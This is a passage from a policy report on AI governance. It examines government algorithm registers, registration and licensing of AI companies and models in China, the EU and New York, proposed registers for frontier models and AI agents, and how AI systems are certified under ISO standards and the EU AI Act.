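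The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak. Interviews can establish that officials reflected on their systems, but not that they then changed or withdrew any. Two findings also suggest that the discipline is limited. First, Amsterdam had run its register for about three years when the region's court of audit examined the city's algorithms. The auditors found that the city still paid little attention to fairness, both in its rules for managing algorithms and in practice, Gemeente.nu reported. Second, if registration had led the ten cities that received requests from Bits of Freedom to put their paperwork in order, they should have been able to find it quickly. Utrecht received its request in March 2025, extended its deadline by two weeks and then missed the new deadline, explaining that the search for documents had taken longer than it expected. Utrecht also delayed its decision so that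 interested parties could respond, so poor filing was not the only cause.

### How people have contested government algorithms

Several prominent challenges to government algorithms began with litigation or journalism. In 2020 a Dutch court banned SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after a coalition of campaign groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. The court objected partly because the government had revealed little about how SyRI worked. A year later, Dutch broadcasters discovered that at least 25 municipalities were using algorithms to profile residents. Anton Ekker, the lawyer who won the SyRI case, complained that there was no clear picture of what municipalities were doing (NL Times, *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents*, 2021).

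Both episodes came before the national register, so they aren't evidence against it. If anything, Ekker's complaint supports having one, because a complete register would have given the broadcasters their list immediately. The SyRI coalition would still have needed a law that the system breached and a court with the power to enforce it to get the ban.

Even a court victory may not produce the information. Civio, a Spanish open-government campaign group, spent years seeking the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. It won in the Supreme Court in 2025 but still did not have the code at the end of that year, according to its *Management Report 2025*. Civio wanted to check whether the program applied the law correctly. A register entry could have told claimants that BOSCO existed, but no register discussed here asks for enough detail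 to make that check possible.

Elected councils could in principle use register entries without going to court, but many are poorly equipped to do so. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), council members doubt that they know enough about AI, and the courts of audit, ombudsmen and journalists who might help them have little capacity or expertise to spare. In *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work* (2025), Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues found surprisingly little political debate in Dutch local government about digital welfare, despite evidence that it had done harm.

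### Trust

The Dutch government wants its register to increase trust in government. Haataja and colleagues also hoped that registers would build trust, while Cath and Jansen feared that they would create too much of it. None of the studies described here can show who was right, because they examined entries and documents or interviewed professionals, and did not measure what the public thought. Governments have set up registers without this evidence, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of experts and governments, had counted 69 active repositories of public algorithms worldwide. The partnership was still planning the interviews and case studies to evaluate them when it published *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025).

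A good experiment would test whether trust depends on the content of a register entry. Researchers could show one group of residents a thorough entry for a well-run system, a second group a vague entry for the same system, and a third group a thorough entry for a badly run one. If trust rose equally in all three groups, Cath and Jansen would be right, since people would be responding to the existence of an entry and not to its content. If the register worked as intended, the third group would trust the system less, which a government that judges its register by whether trust increases would count as a failure.

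### Proposed repairs

Many critics want registration to be compulsory. Bits of Freedom wants the Netherlands to legally require registration of high-impact algorithms. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023) had already suggested a similar duty that would depend on the level of risk. If registration were compulsory, a town that failed to register an algorithm covered by the duty would be in breach, and someone could report it.

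Making registration mandatory does little to improve the quality of entries. US agencies must file inventories, but they leave almost half the fields blank. Canada requires assessments to be published, but very few have been. Someone would also have to look for unregistered systems, which is difficult if agencies don't recognise their own software as an algorithm. Lawmakers can also exempt the most sensitive uses from publication. For example, the EU's database of high-risk AI will have a non-public section for police, migration, asylum and border control.

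Earlier registration would address the complaint that residents hear about a system only once it is running. AlgorithmWatch (2023) proposed requiring everyone who uses a high-risk AI system to register it before deployment. Haataja and colleagues also saw early feedback from citizens as a promising use of registers, although the first two cities listed only systems that had at least reached a pilot. Early entries will only tell residents about a decision sooner unless there is also a deadline for objections and an official who must answer them.

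Blank fields are the easiest problem to fix. *Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (Pénicaud, 2025), which surveyed 34 registers in the EU, recommends that public bodies explain and document missing information, according to Peljto and colleagues. An official could state in one sentence whether an impact assessment is missing because the law did not require it, nobody carried it out, or the agency is keeping it secret. The register's keeper could refuse to publish an entry until it included this explanation.

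Registers would add more transparency if agencies attached their impact assessments. AlgorithmWatch wanted users to file the results of their assessments with their entries, and Lorenz's German proposal has fields for whether an agency made an assessment and what it found. If the Dutch register had required this, Bits of Freedom would not have needed to send ten requests and wait for months. However, only 5 percent of Dutch entries record a rights assessment, so many agencies may have nothing to attach. An assessment is also the agency's own view of its own system. De Troya and colleagues point out that the Dutch assessment of fundamental rights is meant to help an organisation reflect, and that outside auditors can't use it to test compliance. Lorenz likewise wants the register to document reviews, not carry them out. Readers could criticise the reasoning in an attached assessment but would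 still have to trust its facts.

Lorenz also proposes that a register keep every version of an entry, with separate dates for when a fact was true and when someone recorded it. This would prevent entries from disappearing from the homepage for no clear reason, as they did in Amsterdam in 2021. It would also help a person whose case goes back several years, because she needs to know how the system worked at the time of the decision.

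The proposals differ on whom registers should be written for. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's court of audit, which examined the city's register in 2024 and could not tell whom it was meant to inform. Nieuwenhuizen would write for intermediaries, meaning the watchdogs and oversight authorities that can interpret technical detail and act on it. Meijen and Gujela put more weight on ordinary citizens' experience and on making registers accessible to non-experts. A short summary with the technical documents underneath could serve both groups, but an agency with limited time will have to prioritize one.

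The case for intermediaries is stronger. A claimant who reads that a city uses a rule engine learns little she can use, whereas an ombudsman who reads the same entry can compare it with fifty complaints. An ombudsman can also demand documents that the city would never publish. This matters because full publication isn't realistic. De Troya and colleagues explain that the case data is too sensitive to release and that source code without the data doesn't explain individual decisions. But the approach works only if intermediaries have enough staff to read the entries, and in the Netherlands they don't. A government that redesigned its register for experts would therefore also have to pay for some experts outside the government. The redesign also wouldn't tell a claimant that software was involved in her case. For that, the office that writes to her would have to add a sentence to the decision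 letter with a link to the entry.

### What has become visible, and to whom

Registers have made governments more transparent about which systems they admit to using, who runs them, what they are for and, in Canada, who supplied them. The registers include some systems, such as the SVB's profiles, that critics in 2021 did not expect a government to list. So far, they have mainly helped researchers, a few campaign groups and the officials who had to compile the information.

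Registers have done much less to show how well the systems work, whom they harm or how staff use the results, and they still leave out parts of policing and immigration. There is little sign that registers have helped the people whose cases the software handles. The concern that they give false reassurance is plausible but untested. It is most serious where a government treats publishing an entry as all it has to do, because almost everything registers have achieved for outsiders came from people who read an entry and then asked for more information.

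## Registering companies and their models with the state

The registers described so far list what public bodies use. Others hold information that private companies must file with the state, and officials are usually the first to read it. Companies have more reason than cities to withhold information, because their competitors would like to see it. The law therefore has to specify what companies must file and how much of it the state may publish.

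China has run a registration system since 2022. The EU has legislated for one but has not opened it, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### China: filing and permission

China has two registration procedures, both under its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The older one comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. It covers algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or that dispatch workers, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Most large consumer apps could fit that description, and the wording shows that the government wants to control information as well as protect consumers.

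A company must file within ten working days of launching the service. It gives its name, the type of algorithm and the field of use, and submits an assessment of its own algorithm and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. The public can read a short account of what the algorithm is for and how it works, but the self-assessment stays with the authorities. A courier might learn that software assigns the orders and broadly what it takes into account, but not how it affects couriers' pay.

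Formally, this is registration, because the company files after the service is already running. If a company used false material to obtain its filing, the authorities can revoke the filing and issue a warning. In serious cases they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The fine would be negligible for a large platform, but a suspension could be very costly.

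The second procedure covers generative AI services, such as chatbots. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require services that are offered to the public and can shape opinion to undergo a security assessment in addition to the algorithm filing. Officials have created a separate review based on this requirement, and companies wait for the result before they launch. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public at the end of August 2023, after the regulator cleared it.

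A technical document of February 2024 sets the requirements for the service. The company, or a tester it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. Unacceptable content includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and anything contrary to "core socialist values". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a draft standard of this kind as governing the "licensing" of AI models. The Chinese term means filing for the record, but "licensing" is accurate because a company that has not passed cannot lawfully offer the service.

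By the end of 2024 the CAC had cleared 302 generative services. Another 105 applications, built on models that had already passed, had gone through a lighter local registration. The published list gives little more than the service, the company, the place and the date. It doesn't show which answers a chatbot got wrong or what the censors asked the company to change, so the public learns less about chatbots than about recommendation algorithms, even though officials examine chatbots more closely.

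### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions, welfare, policing or border control. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, as amended in 2026, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use the system must also register, but private users need not, so a job applicant will be able to look up a recruitment tool but not the employers who use it. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

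The European Commission's text of *Annex VIII* lists the database's fields, which include the system's purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and a copy of any certificate. There is no field for error rates, but most providers must also file the instructions for use, which the Act requires to state the system's accuracy. Public authorities add a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, of their data protection assessment. Bits of Freedom had to send Dutch municipalities formal requests for documents like these, and campaigners could at least use a summary in the database to work out what to ask for.

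Police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section of the database. Providers file less there than in the public section, even though competitors and suspects cannot read the entries. Providers leave out the description of data and logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The authorities that use the systems omit both impact assessments. The database therefore holds less information about a police facial recognition system than about a CV filter. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read the non-public entries, though they also have other powers to demand documents.

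### Providers who exempt themselves

A provider can also decide, without asking anyone, that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. For example, the system might perform only a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. This exemption does not cover tools that profile people, so the vendor of the fraud-ranking software in the earlier welfare example could not use it.

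The original Act required providers to register these systems too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole in enforcement, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Without an entry, an authority might never find out that a provider had exempted itself.

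In the final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register these systems, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The earlier version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, required both.

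If a company sells software that checks job applications for missing documents, its entry will give the software's purpose and cite the condition about narrow procedural tasks. The entry will not explain why the condition applies, so a reader who suspects that the software also ranks applicants cannot check the company's reasoning. The company must write down its full assessment before selling the product, and national authorities can ask for it, but they first need a reason to single out this entry. Without the field for countries, they will also find it harder to tell which entries concern their own market. Providers of police and border systems do not have to enter the condition.

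Providers write their own entries. *Article 71* of the EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for running the database and helping registrants, but does not require it to check what they enter. National market authorities are responsible for checking. A large company that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

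### Whether the EU database is running

The European Commission's register of high-risk AI systems is not yet in operation. In July, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, on the news site Euractiv, that the Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027. In August 2026, a website called the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* already had a welcome message describing it as "the official database", but it was labelled "POC", which probably stands for proof of concept.

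It is unclear when the registration duty in Article 49 starts. The omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 49, which is in a different section of the same chapter. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026 in its updated timeline. Henning noted that companies might therefore already have to register, in a database that does not exist. More plausibly, the duty has no practical effect before December 2027, because Article 49 applies to systems that are high-risk, or that a provider has exempted, under classification rules that are not yet in force.

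The database will have gaps even after it opens. The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The public will not see police systems, private users or most older products, so the European Commission overstates the database's coverage when it promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on its website.

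### New York: registering the developer

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act targets companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations used in training, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must register.

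Section 1428 of New York's business law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers do not have to wait for approval, so this is a registration and not a licence.

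The statement covers the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, and everyone who held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or the model changes owners.

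None of these fields describes a model, although the office may ask for more. The register mainly shows the office whom to call, who has a financial interest in the developer and who should pay for supervision. The office learns about risk in other ways. For example, developers send it summaries every three months of their assessments of risks from using their own models internally, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

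The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, on top of any other penalty under the Act. A year of violation would cost a developer $365,000, or 0.07 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Publicity might deter a company with a strong reason to hide an owner, but that sum won't.

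| | China: recommendation algorithms | China: generative services | EU database | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Companies whose services can shape opinion | Companies offering such services to the public | Providers of high-risk and self-exempted systems; public authorities that use high-risk ones | Large frontier developers |
| What they file | Type and use of algorithm, self-assessment | Security assessment with test results | Purpose, data, logic, certificate; impact summaries from authorities | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
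| What the public sees | Short description and filing number | Service, company, place and date | Most fields, except for police, migration and border systems | List of developers that have filed |
| Who checks | Officials check that the papers are complete | Officials review the service before launch | National authorities, if they choose to look | The new state office |
| Penalty for a false filing | Revocation, warning, small fine, suspended updates | Loss of permission to operate | Fines for breaching the Act | $1,000 a day until corrected |

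Only China's review of generative services shows officials how a model behaves before launch, and that review includes political censorship. New York's form does not cover what a model can do, and the EU database is organised around particular uses. Hadfield wants a register that would collect information about a model's capabilities without requiring the model to pass a test.

### The case for a national register of models

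Hadfield, a legal scholar, first proposed registration in 2023 with the jurist Tino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The proposal starts from the political scientist James Scott's idea that a state can only govern what is "legible" to it. States recorded land and surnames to collect taxes, and later registered companies, cars, medical devices and securities. In the 2026 paper, Hadfield found it striking that the United States had no register specifically for AI.

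Hadfield argues that this did little harm until about 2022. Most AI systems had one purpose and were part of a product or process, such as a credit check, and regulators already knew who owned it. A single general-purpose model, however, can underlie many products. Governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it, and Hadfield thinks they may similarly need to regulate models as well as the products built on them.

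Officials have few other ways to learn about these models. They can buy a car and crash it, or read a patent to learn how an invention works. But companies keep their models as trade secrets, and academic researchers cannot afford to build their own versions of the largest ones. Leading scientists disagree about the danger, and a government that waits for them to agree will have no evidence of its own. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of threats to humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, considers those fears ridiculous.

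Under the proposal, a developer would register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. For each model, it would disclose how much computing power and data it used, how many parameters the model has (the values adjusted during training), where the data came from, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any standard. The filing would be confidential, like a tax return, and developers would face penalties for fraudulent or incomplete filings. Expert staff would compare all developers' filings to build the knowledge needed to decide whether further rules are necessary.

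Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, just as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. Suspending a registration would then work as an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using the model. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, officials could quickly halt those rivals' models.

### Thresholds, evasion and false filings

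Guha and colleagues objected that a size threshold is a poor guide to danger. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could match a model at New York's threshold with an eighth of the computation, and would not have to register. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would lead to more unremarkable models exceeding the threshold, and the regulator's staff would have to read their registrations.

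Hadfield replies that the threshold should mark where the government's knowledge ends, which need not be where danger begins. The 2023 proposal set it just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, on the expectation that it would move. This is a good answer if the register only collects information, but a weaker one if the register includes an off-switch, because officials could not use the switch on a dangerous model below the threshold. The paper also treats open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as too small to need registering. That is harder to defend now that the best of them are only months behind the strongest commercial models. New York's revenue test leaves another gap, because a start-up with no sales could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training without having to register.

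Some developers will not register. Hadfield would make buyers check for registration, which spreads the work across thousands of companies and reaches foreign developers that want American customers. The EU has a limited version of this rule, since public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find it missing from the database. But buyers' checks cannot catch a model that nobody sells. Criminals can download open weights, and a company can use them for its own work, a case that Hadfield leaves open. A developer can also keep its strongest model for internal use, as leading companies now do. Hadfield's duty to register begins when a developer wants to deploy a model, whereas New York's begins when a large company develops one. New York's rule is better on this point because it can cover models kept for internal use, though its form requires much less information.

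The hardest problem is that registration doesn't verify what a developer files. Penalties discourage lying, and a list of the tests a developer ran would let officials see which ones it skipped. But an honest filing can still be wrong because, as Hadfield stresses, nobody can reliably predict what these models will do. The off-switch could make this worse by discouraging companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, since they must report any they find and risk suspension. Officials could reduce this temptation by requiring particular tests or running their own, but that would go beyond the light registration Hadfield proposed, which requires no particular tests.

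Hadfield would accept that development if the evidence supported it, since the register is meant as a base for later rules. But the power to suspend needs a rule from the first day. Without one, officials could shut down a product that thousands of businesses rely on, and neither the developer nor its customers would know what conditions the model had to meet to be reinstated.

### Registering AI agents

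Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with tools such as email, code or a bank account. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent might have to hire people, sign contracts with suppliers and set prices, and an unpaid supplier would need to know whom to sue.

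The obvious defendant is the person who gave the instruction, but the supplier may be unable to find that person. Company law solves a similar problem by requiring a company to register an address and name someone to receive legal papers, so a creditor does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar register for agents. If the law makes the user or the developer liable, the register would link each agent to that person or firm. If the law eventually lets agents own property and be sued in their own right, the register would also have to record their assets. Anyone dealing with an agent would check its registration, and the state could revoke it if the agent broke the rules.

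This register would have to be public, unlike the one for models, because its users are suppliers, customers and courts. Companies could run private schemes, but these would bind only their members and could not help an outsider harmed by an agent. The register's designers would also have to decide what counts as one agent, since a company may start a thousand copies of the same software and delete them the same day. Registering every copy would fill the register with agents that no longer exist, while a single entry for all of them would not show which copy signed a contract. One solution would be to register the responsible company once and require each copy to carry a traceable number.

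## How AI systems are certified

The registers described so far record what registrants say about themselves, while certification adds a check by an outsider. A committee writes a standard, and an accreditation body approves the certifier. The certifier's staff then examine the evidence, issue a certificate for a stated scope and period, and return later to check whether it should remain valid. These people work for different organisations, and careless work by any one of them can make the certificate misleading.

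### From the standard to the follow-up checks

The main AI standards committees belong to ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, and to CEN and CENELEC, which publish European ones. A good requirement in a standard is specific enough that two certifiers examining the same system reach the same verdict. If a standard says only that a company must test its software for bias, one certifier may accept a test on 50 job applications while another insists on 5,000. Nobody can fix this later, because certifiers can only enforce what is in the standard.

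The accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who all work for the German accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that each EU country has a single national body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and continues to monitor them. Accreditation covers particular activities, so a firm that is competent to inspect lifts must show separately that it can assess AI. Without this control, certifiers could attract clients by being lenient, and buyers would struggle to notice because an unaccredited firm's certificate may look much the same.

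Certifiers rarely examine everything. Suppose a company has 20 AI systems and has neglected to test three of them, and an auditor picks four at random to examine closely. The chance that the auditor picks only tested systems, and so misses the problem, is 17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17, or about 49 percent. A larger sample would help, and so would starting with the riskiest systems.

If the evidence is good enough, the certifier issues a certificate that names the standard, the scope and the expiry date. The company proposes the scope and can define it narrowly. A certificate for its customer-support software gives no information about its credit-scoring tool, even if the company puts the certification logo on its home page.

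During follow-up checks, the certifier looks for changes and new problems, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If it skips these checks, the certificate only reflects the company as it was when the auditors first visited. Even if the certifier withdraws a certificate promptly, a buyer who has already checked it may not find out unless they look at the certifier's list again.

### Certifying an organisation or a product

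ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess the risks its AI systems pose and their effects on people, choose controls to address those risks, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The organisation also decides how much risk to accept.

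Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It makes a certificate valid for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. Without such requirements, a certifier could send an auditor who understands quality management but would not notice that a company had tested a model on its training data.

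Product certifiers follow separate rules, set out in ISO/IEC 17065. They examine the product itself and compare it with the limits in a standard. A standard for kettles can state how much current may leak from the casing. Such a limit is much harder to write for AI, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time may be fine for recommending films but dangerous for reading cancer scans.

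### A valid certificate and a bad model

A hypothetical firm sells software that screens job applications, and it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the software's design, testing and support. Under the firm's procedures, staff must test every new version on past applications and record the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects. A manager may approve the version only if that share is below 15 percent. Staff must also log complaints and review them every three months.

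Staff test the newest version on 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 of whom have taken a career break. The software rejects 108 of the 900 applicants without a break (12 percent) and 30 of the 100 with one (30 percent). That makes 138 wrong rejections, or 13.8 percent, so the manager signs. The certifier's auditor finds the test report, the signature and the complaints log in order. The certificate remains valid, even though the software rejects qualified people with a career break two and a half times as often as those without one.

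Nobody cheated, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and the firm itself chose the 15 percent limit and chose to apply it to the average. A demanding auditor could ask why the firm overlooked career breaks when it assessed the software's effects on people, and might record a shortcoming. The firm could then document that it had considered the gap and accepted it. The firm would be more likely to lose its certificate if staff had skipped the test or the manager had approved a version that exceeded the limit.

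The certificate is still useful to an employer choosing software. The firm has test results and someone responsible for them, and if applicants with career breaks complain, its staff have a routine that might reveal the pattern. An employer who wants the error rates has to ask for them, but a certified firm should be able to provide them.

### Who assesses a system under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider may sell a high-risk system or put it into use. For some systems, the assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, however, the provider assesses its own system and issues a declaration instead of receiving a certificate. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out who assesses which systems. The dates in the table come from the 2026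 amendment, the Digital Omnibus.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, welfare, credit and the remaining uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
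| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product; often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Biometric systems identify people by their faces or bodies, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, the national market authority acts as the notified body. Once the EU has cited a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. If no suitable standard exists, the European Commission can issue "common specifications" that serve the same purpose.

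In the earlier example, the vendor of the software that ranks benefit claimants would assess its own product, even though errors could leave a family without income. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to such uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and if the law on that product requires a third-party check. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this neglects risks specific to AI because it relies on classifications that lawmakers drew up for other purposes. They also question whether the inspection procedures in those product laws are suitable for AI.

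The amendment does not resolve this criticism. In it, the European Parliament and Council state that a product need not go to a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. If the law on the product lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they may still do so, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amendment also removes machinery from this procedure, and the EU will instead add the AI requirements to its machinery law.

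### From the technical file to the CE mark

Annex VI of the Act sets out the steps of a self-assessment (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then examines its technical file to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the file.

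The technical file is the most informative document in the procedure. It must describe the system's purpose, design and training data, the measures for human oversight, the known risks and the plan for monitoring. It must also include signed and dated test reports and the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. The file for the recruitment software should show the gap between 12 and 30 percent if the provider treats people with career breaks as such a group. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no number, so the provider decides whether the gap is acceptable. Authorities can demand the file for ten years after the system goes on sale, but the public cannot read it.

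A notified body examines the same file and the provider's quality management system. It can ask for the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are not satisfactory. If nothing else settles the matter, it can inspect the trained model. Once satisfied, it issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system.

Under either procedure, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE mark. For software, the mark can be digital. If the procedure involved a notified body, that body's identification number follows the mark. So if a recruitment tool's CE mark has no number, the provider is vouching for its own product.

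The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits certificates to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can renew a certificate after a reassessment. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Self-assessed systems do not receive a certificate. Their provider must keep its declaration up to date but does not have to repeat the assessment by a fixed date.

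Both kinds of system need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the recruitment firm began selling its software to universities for admissions, the purpose would change and the firm would need a new assessment. If it retrained the model every month, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the original file specified those changes, because changes specified in advance do not count as substantial for systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as the assessor will accept. The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on applying this rule, according to its list of planned guidance on IPEX, a site for exchanges between EU parliaments.

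A customer can also trigger a new assessment. If a welfare office substantially modifies a high-risk tool that it bought, the office becomes the provider and takes over the duty to assess it. Because the office would struggle to do this without the vendor's help, the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the original vendor to share technical documentation and known limitations and to provide access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, but that exception would not apply to a tool that is already high-risk.

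### The missing standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available, and the rest were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17, but must still show by other means that its data, accuracy and human oversight meet the law. This legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything".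 The recruitment firm in the example could follow EN 18286 carefully without changing the software it sells.

Firms cannot simply use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of EN 18286. BSI, a British standards and certification company, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). It concluded that neither standard matches the legal duties as written. For example, Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment, and BSI found nothing equivalent in either standard. BSI earns money from certification and training, so it benefits if firms think they need another standard, but this gap follows from the purpose of the documents. An international committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations everywhere, so it could not have included one region's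 procedure.

The missing standards also affect who assesses a system. A provider of facial recognition can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements for the system, which EN 18286 does not cover. Unless more standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Manufacturers that hoped to avoid a notified body by following standards would face the same problem in August 2028.

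### The supply of notified bodies

Very few organisations have prepared for this work. The testing company DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Its accreditation covers biometric systems. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation for the same systems. The Dutch accreditation council accredited both companies. An accredited company becomes a notified body only after a national authority designates it and notifies the Commission.

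EU member states had until August 2025 to choose that authority, but by 17 June 2026 only 9 of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had taken some steps, and 6 had designated neither.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of approved assessors would delay new products and undermine enforcement. It expected unclear rules to make the shortage worse (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Developers who don't know what to submit send incomplete applications, which take assessors longer to review. Team-NB wanted officials to rely on the approvals its members already had. Its members would benefit from this, but they have also experienced a similar bottleneck under the EU's medical device laws.

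The amendment partly meets this request. Where the product law allows it, an organisation can file a single application to become a notified body under both that law and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products may also assess high-risk AI for an 18-month transitional period, if their national authority has already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect. A backlog of applications at the national authorities could therefore leave manufacturers short of assessors when they first need them.

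The amendment also introduces codes that specify which types of AI each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product or the biometric use, and others refer to the underlying technology. This should prevent a body with expertise in X-ray machines but not language models from certifying a language model used in a hospital.

### What the new dates change

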